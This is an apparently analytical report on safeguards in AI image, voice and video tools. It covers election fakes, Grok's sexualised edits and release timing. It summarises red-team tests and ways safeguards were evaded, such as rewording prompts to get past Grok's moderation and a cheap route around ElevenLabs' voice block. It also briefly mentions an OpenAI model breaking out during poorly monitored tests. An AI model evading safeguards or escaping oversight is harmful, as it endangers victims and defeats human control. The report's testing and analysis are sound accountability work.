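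Eddie Perez, who once worked on information integrity at Twitter, objected to the timing as much as to the product. "Why on earth would somebody roll something out like this?" he asked in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). A launch that close to an election leaves little time for outsiders to test a tool and for the company to fix the problems they find. The company also cannot learn from a quieter period first, which is the main argument for releasing early. The accord called for companies to take reasonable precautions, but a signatory still launched a poorly guarded tool in August of an election year.

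### OpenAI relaxes its limits on public figures

OpenAI's best election safeguard in 2024 was its refusal to depict candidates. The company gave up much of this safeguard in March 2025, when it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT, based on its GPT-4o model. The generator no longer blocked images of adult public figures by default, though public figures could opt out. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described the change as a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real harm.

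The Tow Center's test of public figures at a protest shows how much had changed. Columbia Journalism Review reported that ChatGPT's generator depicted about half of the fifteen people in the test. They included JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York, a city that voted that November. (A politician at a protest is not a deceptive picture in itself, so the test measured whether a tool would depict someone, not whether it would help to smear them.)

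The change had a reasonable case behind it, since the old rule also blocked satire and ordinary illustration. But an opt-out works better for a president than for a candidate for county clerk, who probably has no staff to monitor AI products and may never learn that the option exists. In a midterm year, more than 800 major-party candidates run for the House of Representatives alone.

Limits also varied within OpenAI. Its video app, Sora, was the most restricted of the six tools in the Tow Center's test, and Grok was the least. Yet in October 2025, Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of the 20 false news claims that NewsGuard tested, including one of an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. The results are consistent because the Tow Center asked for famous people, while most false news stories need only a stranger in an official-looking setting.

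Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image generator released the next month, did even worse, illustrating all 30 false claims NewsGuard gave it. Neither NewsGuard test was limited to elections, but both came about a year before the midterms, so OpenAI and Google had plenty of time to act on these warnings about their current products.

### Text safeguards and image safeguards in 2026

The Brennan Center's tests from February to August 2026 covered both text and media. In the first part, researchers took false claims from election deniers' social media feeds and presented them to six chatbots while posing as people who believed them. All six rejected every conspiracy theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. Norden told Hendrix that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to flatter users and end up agreeing with them.

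A larger test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) reached a similar result. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026) found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. Some models were less firm than others, with Meta's Muse Spark giving ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of the misleading claims and Gemini to 18%. ISD collected 2,400 responses, 400 from each model, to questions tailored to ten states, including Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania.

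In the second part of the Brennan Center's study, every tool produced some deceptive media when researchers asked for it. The results included a fake raid on a voter registration drive and a fake federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Sometimes a tool added convincing details that the researchers hadn't requested, such as government seals or the names of real officials.

The contrast depends partly on whether the output is text or pictures, and partly on what the user asks for. All the major chatbots advised the researchers on how to make their fakes convincing. Most then refused to write a batch of 100 image prompts for use in other tools, but Grok wrote one every time the researchers ran the test. A chatbot that won't agree with a conspiracy theory may therefore still help someone promote it.

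Safeguards for speech were also among the weaker ones. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three voice assistants for NewsGuard in February. When prompted to, ChatGPT Voice produced false claims in realistic, radio-style audio 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every request. The assistants used their own voices rather than cloned ones. The results show that a company's safeguards against false claims in its text chatbot do not necessarily carry over to its other products.

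One likely reason for the gap is that a model can check a false sentence against what it has learned, and many published sources debunk claims about rigged voting machines. A picture of a person at a ballot box isn't true or false until somebody captions it, so the system has to judge how the picture could be used, which is harder than judging whether a statement is true. The gap also reflects priorities. Ahmed argues that companies have already dealt with election disinformation in text and could apply much of that work to images with modest changes.

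The success with text was limited, because half of the chatbots' answers in the Brennan Center's study contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, even though they rejected the conspiracy theory. For example, Claude correctly explained why one bribed worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Some of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. AI companies could not have prevented that, but they could check their links.

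Chatbots seem to have more trouble with practical questions than with conspiracy theories. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that in early 2024, experts rated about half of 130 answers from five models inaccurate. The day before the 2026 midterms, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. The two reviews used different tasks, so the similar figures do not prove that accuracy stayed the same.

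The same weakness appeared in Brazil. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) describes a study by the campaign group Ekō in which Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave false or misleading information and recommended candidates, in breach of electoral law. These are malfunctions rather than misuse, but they matter for timing because a fix released after the election can't help a voter who was given the wrong polling date.

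### Labels that chatbots do not read

Voters might still learn that a picture is fake by asking a chatbot, as many people now do about pictures they see online. The Brennan Center therefore gave the chatbots some of the fakes from its own tests. Most failed to recognise them, including fakes they had generated themselves. Some answers linked a picture to an event that never happened or credited it to a real photographer.

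Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer free public tools for detecting synthetic media. The Brennan Center then repeated its test, and *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October that most chatbots were not checking for the provenance data.

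This safeguard was on time, since the law took effect three months before the midterms. But it did little for a voter who uploaded a suspicious picture to a chatbot and asked whether it was real. The voter would have had to guess which company's product made the picture, then find that company's detection tool. OpenAI's tool, for instance, looks for marks left by OpenAI's products. PolitiFact's staff can take these steps, but most voters probably won't.

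### The October repeat

When the Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October, Ahmed and Doyle found real improvement at only one of the six companies. Meta AI and Gemini had become easier to misuse, and the other three tools had changed little. Gemini's pictures were also more realistic than in the spring and no longer had a visible watermark, though EconoTimes notes that an invisible one remained.

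OpenAI was the company that improved. Besides switching to cartoons, it had narrowed the gap between ChatGPT's fast and slow versions. The fast version now turned the fake Homeland Security memo from the spring tests into a cartoon, and the slower version refused to make it.

The lack of progress at the other five companies is the most worrying part, because they had months of notice. The Brennan Center contacted the major AI companies in August, the day it published its findings.

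### Why two October tests of ChatGPT seem to disagree

A few days after the Brennan Center praised OpenAI, another test seemed to contradict that praise. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), the French edition of a report dated October 28, found that OpenAI's new image generator produced false pictures of midterm candidates 80% of the time.

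The Brennan Center and NewsGuard disagree mostly because they used different prompts. The Brennan Center asked for scenes of election fraud, while NewsGuard asked for false and embarrassing pictures of candidates. OpenAI's October rule covers scenes of election interference and scenes that may discourage voting, but not a candidate in an invented scandal. A system that followed the rule perfectly could therefore answer every Brennan Center request with a cartoon and still produce a realistic picture for most of NewsGuard's.

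Versions 2.5 and 2.6 of ChatGPT Images appeared so close together that two groups testing "ChatGPT" in the same month may have tested different models, which may partly explain their different results. Timing is a less likely explanation. The two reports appeared within a week of each other, both after OpenAI had announced the cartoon rule, so NewsGuard is unlikely to have tested the product before the safeguard arrived.

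Set beside the results from 2024, the October tests show that OpenAI's protection has changed places.

| | Fake scenes of voting | Fake pictures of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, March 2024 | Realistic fakes for 55% of prompts | Blocked every prompt |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Cartoons | False pictures 80% of the time |

OpenAI fixed the weakness that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found in its safeguards against fake pictures of ballot fraud, but by then it had relaxed its safeguard against fake pictures of candidates, which the Center had found to work. Whether voters were better protected overall depends on which kind of fake does more damage. Fake pictures of ballot fraud may do more, because they can cast doubt on every race on the ballot and have no obvious victim to deny them, while a fake picture of a candidate can hurt one person in one race, and that person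 has a strong reason to deny it quickly. By that reasoning, OpenAI chose to guard against the more damaging kind in 2026. But it had already shown in 2024 that it could refuse pictures of candidates, and nothing about the cartoon rule required it to stop refusing them.

OpenAI could extend the rule to realistic pictures of a candidate committing a crime or in some other damaging scene. The extended rule would be harder to apply, because a filter would have to recognise hundreds of little-known candidates and distinguish smears from illustrations of real events.

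### How much weight the rates can bear

Most of these tests are small. In NewsGuard's test, Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of 20 claims, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94% for the true rate. Nano Banana Pro's 30 out of 30 gives an interval of about 88% to 100%. The two ranges overlap, so these tests do not firmly establish that Google's tool was worse than OpenAI's.

The number of prompts also determines what a figure such as 80% can mean:

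| Result | Range of true rates (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's larger test can distinguish the best-scoring tool, ChatGPT Plus, from the worst, Midjourney. With 40 prompts per tool, the range is about 15% to 44% for ChatGPT Plus and about 48% to 79% for Midjourney. The test cannot rank ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Image Creator with any confidence.

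All these ranges are calculated as if the prompts were a random sample. Researchers rightly choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, because harmless requests would not reveal failures. A 41% failure rate therefore describes how often the tools fail when somebody makes a reasonable effort to get a fake. It does not mean that 41% of election pictures from these tools are disinformation.

Testers differ on how much effort counts as reasonable. If a tool complies with 30% of single requests, a tester who allows three independent tries will record a failure 66% of the time. On the same prompts in the same test, ChatGPT Plus scored 0% on plain requests and 28% after rewording. Comparing one group's rate in 2024 with another group's rate in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of whether safeguards improved. The Brennan Center's comparison is stronger because it ran the same prompts twice, although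 it reports "consistently" getting cartoons and gives no rate. If the researchers had tried 20 prompts and got 20 cartoons, the true failure rate could still be around 14%.

A tool can also make a fake that causes no harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to connect fakes to harm in 2024. It found political fakes in Midjourney's public record of users' pictures, which is good evidence that people wanted such pictures. It also reported that fact-checking notes mentioning AI on X had grown by an average of 130% a month for a year. That figure is hard to take at face value, because steady growth at that rate would multiply the number of notes about 22,000 times in twelve months. More likely, a few months with very low starting numbers pulled up the average.

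EconoTimes reports that by October 26, 2026, NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, and that 14 of the claims alleged election fraud. X accounted for 57% of the appearances. The count includes both AI fakes and ordinary rumours, and it doesn't measure how many people saw or believed them.

A better measure would combine the two kinds of evidence by identifying which tools made the fakes that people actually shared. Watermarks could make this possible for some products, and PolitiFact used one to trace the fake picture of the Californian voter. If researchers checked every suspicious picture in a count like NewsGuard's the same way, they could compare companies by the fakes in circulation. The comparison would favour companies whose watermarks are easy to remove and would miss most open-weight models, but it would use fakes made by real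 forgers instead of researchers' imitations.

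## What happened when safeguards were added after launch

Three AI launches harmed people, and each company added safeguards after complaints. ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service in 2023, OpenAI released the video app Sora 2 in 2025, and a few months later xAI let people edit photographs on X by asking Grok.

| | ElevenLabs | Sora 2 | Grok image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk known | By launch, since copying voices was the point of the product | By July 2022, when OpenAI blocked requests for public figures in DALL-E 2 | May 2025 |
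| Launch | January 23, 2023 | End of September 2025 | Late December 2025 |
| Misuse reported | January 30, 2023 | By mid-October 2025 | Within days |
| First fix | February 1, 2023 | October 16, 2025 | January 9, 2026 |
| Working safeguard | May 2024, for leading American and British politicians | October 16, 2025, for one person, if the block held | None by late March 2026 |

### ElevenLabs and the voice of a president

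ElevenLabs developed its software to dub films, audiobooks and games into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice. Gizmodo reported that the company opened a test version to the public on January 23, 2023. Anyone could upload a short recording of a person, type some text and get a realistic clip of that person's voice reading it.

Within a week, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were sharing clips in the voices of Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and other celebrities, as Vice first reported. Fortune (2023) described one in which Watson seemed to read from *Mein Kampf* and another in which Bill Gates seemed to say that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS. A fake clip of Joe Biden reading transphobic text also circulated, about a year before the New Hampshire robocalls.

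ElevenLabs reacted quickly, asking the public for suggestions and publishing its own ideas. According to International Business Times, these were to take payment details or check identity documents, have customers read out a set text to prove that a voice was theirs, or approve every cloning request by hand. By February 1, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023), the company had decided to stop free users from creating custom voices, ban abusive accounts and release a tool for detecting audio generated by its software.

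Requiring payment was the mildest of ElevenLabs's ideas. It probably deterred pranksters who wanted to stay anonymous, but it could not stop someone willing to pay. In January 2024, a political ally of Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger for the Democratic nomination, used ElevenLabs to make a fake Biden robocall, according to GZERO Media. Fortune (2024) reported that voice cloning already required a credit card, and that the company's rules allowed clones of politicians if listeners could tell the clip was a parody. ElevenLabs banned the account after the calls had gone out.

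The next month ElevenLabs introduced "no-go voices", which it described as a safeguard that detects and blocks attempts to clone the voices of candidates for president or prime minister, starting with those in the United States and Britain. Reporters soon found a way to clone Biden's voice anyway, using a service that cost new customers $1 a month, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*.

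By May the block was working better. In tests for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), ElevenLabs stopped all 25 attempts to clone Biden, Trump, Harris and the two main British party leaders. But it produced convincing clips in 14 of 15 attempts to clone Emmanuel Macron and two senior European Union officials, shortly before the European Parliament elections. This suggests that ElevenLabs had a working technique but had not yet applied it to enough people.

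ElevenLabs widened the list before the US election that November. *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) says the list then covered hundreds of politicians and celebrities. The company added that "we can't foresee every way that our tools may be used". That is true of voice cloning in general, but it is a weak defence here because people had heard a fake Biden voice within weeks of the launch.

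The safeguard delay was nine days if the payment rule was enough, about a year if measured to the announcement of the no-go voices, and more than 15 months if measured to the first test in which the block worked. The last figure is the fairest for cloned voices of candidates.

### Sora 2 and Martin Luther King

Sora 2 had a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a law journal blog post. Its users made videos of dead celebrities, including the actor Robin Williams and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Michigan Public reported that videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things.

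Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice complained that users were treating his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, Fortune (2025) reported. On October 16, within three weeks of Sora 2's launch, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* notes that OpenAI acted only after the estate asked.

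OpenAI defended its original approach in the joint statement by citing "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures," but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how people use their likeness. Graves's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (2025) quotes the statement. Other estates could also ask OpenAI to block the use of a likeness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025).

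The free-speech argument is a good reason not to block videos of everyone who has died, since a teacher may want one of Abraham Lincoln, but it is a weaker reason for making families complain first. OpenAI could have blocked videos of people who died within living memory unless their families allowed them. Instead, relatives had to find the videos and contact the company, which is easier for the King estate than for a minor actor's family.

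OpenAI also had the experience to act earlier. It had refused requests for pictures of public figures in DALL-E 2 three years before, and for pictures of presidential candidates in ChatGPT in 2024. Blocking one very famous name would have been among the easiest safeguards to build, but it would not have prevented the invented news scenes that NewsGuard got from Sora 2 that same month.

### The warnings about Grok

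xAI had more specific warnings than either of the other companies. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported on May 6 that people were replying to women's photographs with the request "remove her clothes", and that Grok was posting altered pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. Newcombe added that Grok refused requests for complete nudity.

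The company was able to fix this quickly. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* found that Grok was refusing such requests for images posted after May 7, the day after Maiberg's article.

In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that allowed nudity. Fifteen consumer and safety groups asked American authorities to investigate it. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), quotes a journalist who got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. She wrote that Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against this.

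The Spicy setting did not yet work on real photographs that users uploaded. The groups warned that xAI could drop this limit at any time, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Few public forecasts of misuse have been as good. The groups named the kind of misuse, its form, the decision that would lead to it and, loosely, its scale.

In late December, xAI introduced a feature that let people alter photographs on X by asking Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making a sexual deepfake had usually taken four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, making the picture in private and posting it. With Grok, users could do all of this in one public reply, often beneath the victim's own post.

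Musk drew attention to the feature on December 31 by sharing a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Not all of them were sexual, but Grok was again following the instruction "remove her clothes." Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* begins by saying that the January headlines seemed like old news to its reporter.

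### How researchers counted the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the scale of the misuse from a random sample of 20,000 images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok had posted about 4.6 million images over roughly 11 days from December 29. The Center used an AI tool to find sexualised images, defined as photorealistic pictures of people in sexual situations or positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. A spokesperson said staff had also reviewed the sample manually, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

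The Center's table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. Each image in the sample represented about 231 on X, so the estimates were:

12,995 × 231 ≈ 3 million sexualised images

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

The first figure has a small margin of sampling error, about 30,000 images either way at 95% confidence. The second is based on only 101 images, so its margin is proportionally larger, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

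The Center's definition limits its estimate of three million images more than its sampling does. The Center did not look at the requests, so the estimate includes pictures of people who never existed and of adults who asked Grok to edit their own photographs. It also includes pictures of people in ordinary swimwear. The estimate therefore does not measure how many people were victims or how many images broke the law.

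Two other counts used different methods. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and counted only sexualised images of women. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the five other leading sites for such deepfakes averaged 79.

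| Count | Period | Share of Grok's images | Sexualised images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | 65% | 273,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 9 days | At least 41% (women only) | 200,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours | 85% | 161,000 |

The shares differ a lot, as expected with three different definitions, but every method gives well over 100,000 images a day. Earlier figures did not show this scale. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on December 31 in the part of the stream it was watching.

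Musk wrote on January 14 that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The Center's estimate does not directly contradict him, because a child in a bikini is not naked. In one example from its sample, someone had used Grok to alter a schoolgirl's selfie to show her in a bikini, which is serious misuse whether or not it fits Musk's description. Indicator also reported that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

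### What each day of delay added

Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute. On average, each day without a working safeguard added 273,000 sexualised images, about 2,100 of which appeared to show children. A safeguard that arrives earlier prevents roughly

images prevented = images per day × days earlier × share the safeguard blocks

If the January 14 block had stopped 80% of such images (an invented figure), having it in place one day sooner during the surge would have prevented about 218,000 of them.

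The daily rate varied widely around this average. Grok published about 35,000 images of all kinds a day before Musk's posts and about 490,000 a day afterwards. A block on December 30 would have preceded almost all of the surge, but by January 7 most of it had already happened. Multiplying 273,000 by the five days between the first limit and the block would overstate the total, because Conger and colleagues report that the limit greatly reduced the number of images.

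These figures weaken any argument for delaying safeguards in order to learn from how people use a system. Grok made an average of more than 11,000 sexualised images an hour. A safety team could have learned what users wanted from a few hundred images, which xAI could have collected from a small trial or its own records from May.

### The limit, the block and what got through

On January 9, xAI restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. The reasoning resembled that of ElevenLabs three years earlier: a customer who pays by card is easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and that the measure could at best identify offenders after they had made the images. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the restriction turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

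TechSpot (2026) reported that the limit applied only when free users replied publicly to Grok, and that they could still edit images on X's desktop site or by holding a finger on a picture in its app.

On January 14, X said it had taken "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people, including for paying users, to show them in bikinis and other revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images throughout X in countries where they are illegal. Musk then asked his followers whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation". Other developers have testers try this before a launch. TechSpot reports that The Verge was able to get around the moderation, often just by changing the wording. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate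 app and website had no such restriction.

To measure the misuse that remained after the safeguards were added, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27. Of these, 50,041 contained a generated image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of those as sexualised edits of real people, and a researcher who checked every flagged case confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users said they were the person in the picture. Excluding those leaves 1,469 cases, so the likely rate of nonconsensual images is 2.94%.

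The 65% and 3% figures measure different things. The Center counted any picture of someone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only pictures that complied with an explicit request to sexualise a person. Some of the fall is almost certainly real, because the block covered the most popular request. Even so, Fontana and colleagues found cases throughout the period, with about 41 confirmed cases a day in their sample alone. By the strict reading of "working", Grok still had no working safeguard three months after the feature launched.

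Later reports had similar findings. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Reuters found that Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened an investigation in January, and that October it began deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists a duty to assess the risk of illegal content, so the case may produce an official finding on how well X looked for this misuse.

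X placed the responsibility on users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot (2026) said that people who ask Grok for illegal material will face the same penalties as people who upload it. X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. In January, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI. Users were responsible for what they asked for, but that does not explain why Grok fulfilled a request in December that it had refused in May.

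### Which fixes could have come first

A quick fix after a scandal is evidence that the company could have made it earlier. ElevenLabs changed its payment rule in two days, and Grok's first refusals appeared within about a day. The evidence is imperfect, because a company in trouble can put all its engineers on one problem, and a safeguard built in a hurry may let some misuse through. But neither of these measures needed new research.

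These safeguards would also have had little effect on honest users. Hardly anyone has a good reason to publicly edit a stranger's photograph to undress them. Blocking candidates' voices affects honest users slightly more, since ElevenLabs has helped lawmakers who lost their voices to speak again, but the company could approve those few cases by hand. Blocking King's likeness in Sora 2 affects honest users most, because it also stops respectful films about him.

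Other safeguards did need evidence from real use. Fontana and colleagues sorted the successful requests into 11 types, including new outfits, transparent fabric, changed poses and enlarged body parts. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two types. Many of the edits look harmless on their own, and some users supplied the costume as a second picture, so the text alone revealed little about the edit. A team planning before launch would have thought of bikinis but probably not of all these combinations.

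xAI could have avoided the need for such a list by launching with a cruder rule, namely no edits to photographs of real people, and relaxing it later, as OpenAI had done with faces in DALL-E 2. xAI's own August product had already kept the Spicy setting away from uploaded photographs.

After launch, a company can also see which users offend repeatedly. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 cases, and nine of them accounted for a fifth. Suspending those nine accounts could have noticeably reduced the number of cases, at least until their owners opened new ones. A company can't identify these users before launch, but it can have staff ready to act against them in the first week.

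### What a later fix could not undo

A new safeguard stops future images but doesn't remove existing ones. On January 15, the day after X's block, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget. If the sample was representative, about 6,800 such images remained on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

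Victims had little power to speed up removal. Many told Nolan that X had not answered their reports. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images to X and saw none removed in three weeks, while copyright complaints got quick results. X could therefore take pictures down promptly when it chose to, so part of the lasting harm came from slow removal rather than the late safeguard. But no platform can delete copies that people have saved.

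Deleting a picture may not fully remedy the harm to the person shown. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about sexual image abuse, which found isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress. That research predates Grok and covers real photographs as well as fakes, so it does not measure the effects of an edited bikini picture.

The damage from the Biden robocall, by contrast, could be undone only until voting closed. A response within hours would have undone much of it, because voters who heard the call and then saw a correction could still go to the polls. ElevenLabs' ban on the account and its later block could protect only future elections. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

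The King videos probably deceived fewer people, since most viewers know he died long before anyone could film him that way. They mainly harmed his family and the people demeaned by the racist stereotypes. OpenAI could stop Sora from making more, but the clips had already spread to other social networks, where the company could not remove them.

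## What decides when models and safeguards are released

Engineering time doesn't explain why the quick fixes at ElevenLabs and xAI were missing at launch.

Companies choose release dates in private, so the evidence about their reasons comes from employees who talked to reporters, the companies' written rules, and the order of events. This evidence is much stronger for some reasons than for others.

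| Possible cause | What it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch dates fixed in advance | How long staff can test | Strong for one launch in 2024, fairly strong since |
| Rivals' launches | Launch dates and how strict safeguards are | Moderate: companies admit the pressure, but little ties a particular date to it |
| Commercial targets | Launch dates | Weak: hard to separate from rivalry |
| Technical readiness | Release of the most dangerous models | Strong for cyberattacks, weak for election fakes |
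| Public criticism | When a missing safeguard arrives | Strong, though many companies ignore it |
| Law | Published reports and provenance data | Fairly strong where a law sets a date |
| Fear of seeming politically biased | Which election safeguards a company adds | Weak: plausible but undocumented |

### Testing time at OpenAI

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by leadership. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into one week.

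A member of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. In its account of its safety practices that year, OpenAI reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o, so the week of tests for catastrophic risks was only part of the company's safety work.

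OpenAI's backup plan is better evidence of its priorities than either side's description of the week. In April, the preparedness team and company leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that a bad result would have changed which model OpenAI launched without delaying the launch.

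OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Eleven months after the launch, the Financial Times reported that testing time had instead fallen from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight OpenAI staff members and outside testers (TechBriefly, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*, 2025). GPT-4's testers had six months, and they found some of its dangers only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should have become more cautious as its models improved.

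OpenAI credited automation for the faster pace. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. In the framework it published that same month, OpenAI also called for automated tests that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment".

Automation can replace some of the lost months, but probably not all of them. Suppose expert testers have a 2% chance each day of discovering a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to look for. They would have a 97% chance of finding it within 180 days, 70% within 60 days and 10% within five days. To do as well in five days as in 180, they would have to search 36 times as fast. Software can easily run existing test questions that much faster, but it is much less clear that it can speed up the search for attacks nobody has imagined by the same amount.

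The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested unfinished versions of its models, called "checkpoints". A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, testing them gives staff more time before launch, but outsiders cannot check how similar the versions are.

### Testing time in 2026

The most recent account, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), is a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Straits Times and based on emails that reporters saw. It describes how, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

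The two employees said OpenAI took no extra precautions after their warning, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said it had slowed some of its development and needed to improve faster.

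These emails concern how closely OpenAI watched its tests rather than how long the tests lasted, and a model that breaks out on its own is not a case of misuse. But the executives' answer is consistent with the 2024 backup plan, because in both cases the launch date was fixed and the safety work had to fit around it.

It is also unclear how many people OpenAI now has to do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times said the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI insists the team still exists. Nearly all the evidence on testing time is about OpenAI, whose current and former staff have often talked to reporters, so it gives no reason to think other developers test for longer.

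### System cards that came late or never

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released on April 14, 2025, because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

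The next day, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release" and cited GPT-4o as an example. But it had published the GPT-4o findings twelve weeks after releasing the model, so findings published "with" a release may come weeks later. The promise also lets OpenAI decide which models count as frontier models.

A system card can come out late even when the tests were done on time, as with GPT-4o, whose evaluations OpenAI finished before launch. The main drawback of a late card is that outside experts can't point out a gap while the company could still fix it. OpenAI published its main findings on Astra two days before its release, which was better but still left too little time for anyone else to repeat the tests.

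### The incentive to launch

A company can believe its own risk estimate and still gain by launching too early, because other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a developer needs one more week to finish a filter. Waiting would cost it $2 million and prevent $3 million in expected harm, so under the Hand formula it should wait. But if only a tenth of that harm would fall on the developer, through bad publicity and a few legal settlements, it would be spending $2 million to save itself $300,000. Launching without the filter would leave the developer $1.7 million better off and everyone else $2.7 million worse off.

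The developer gains by waiting only if

s × H > C

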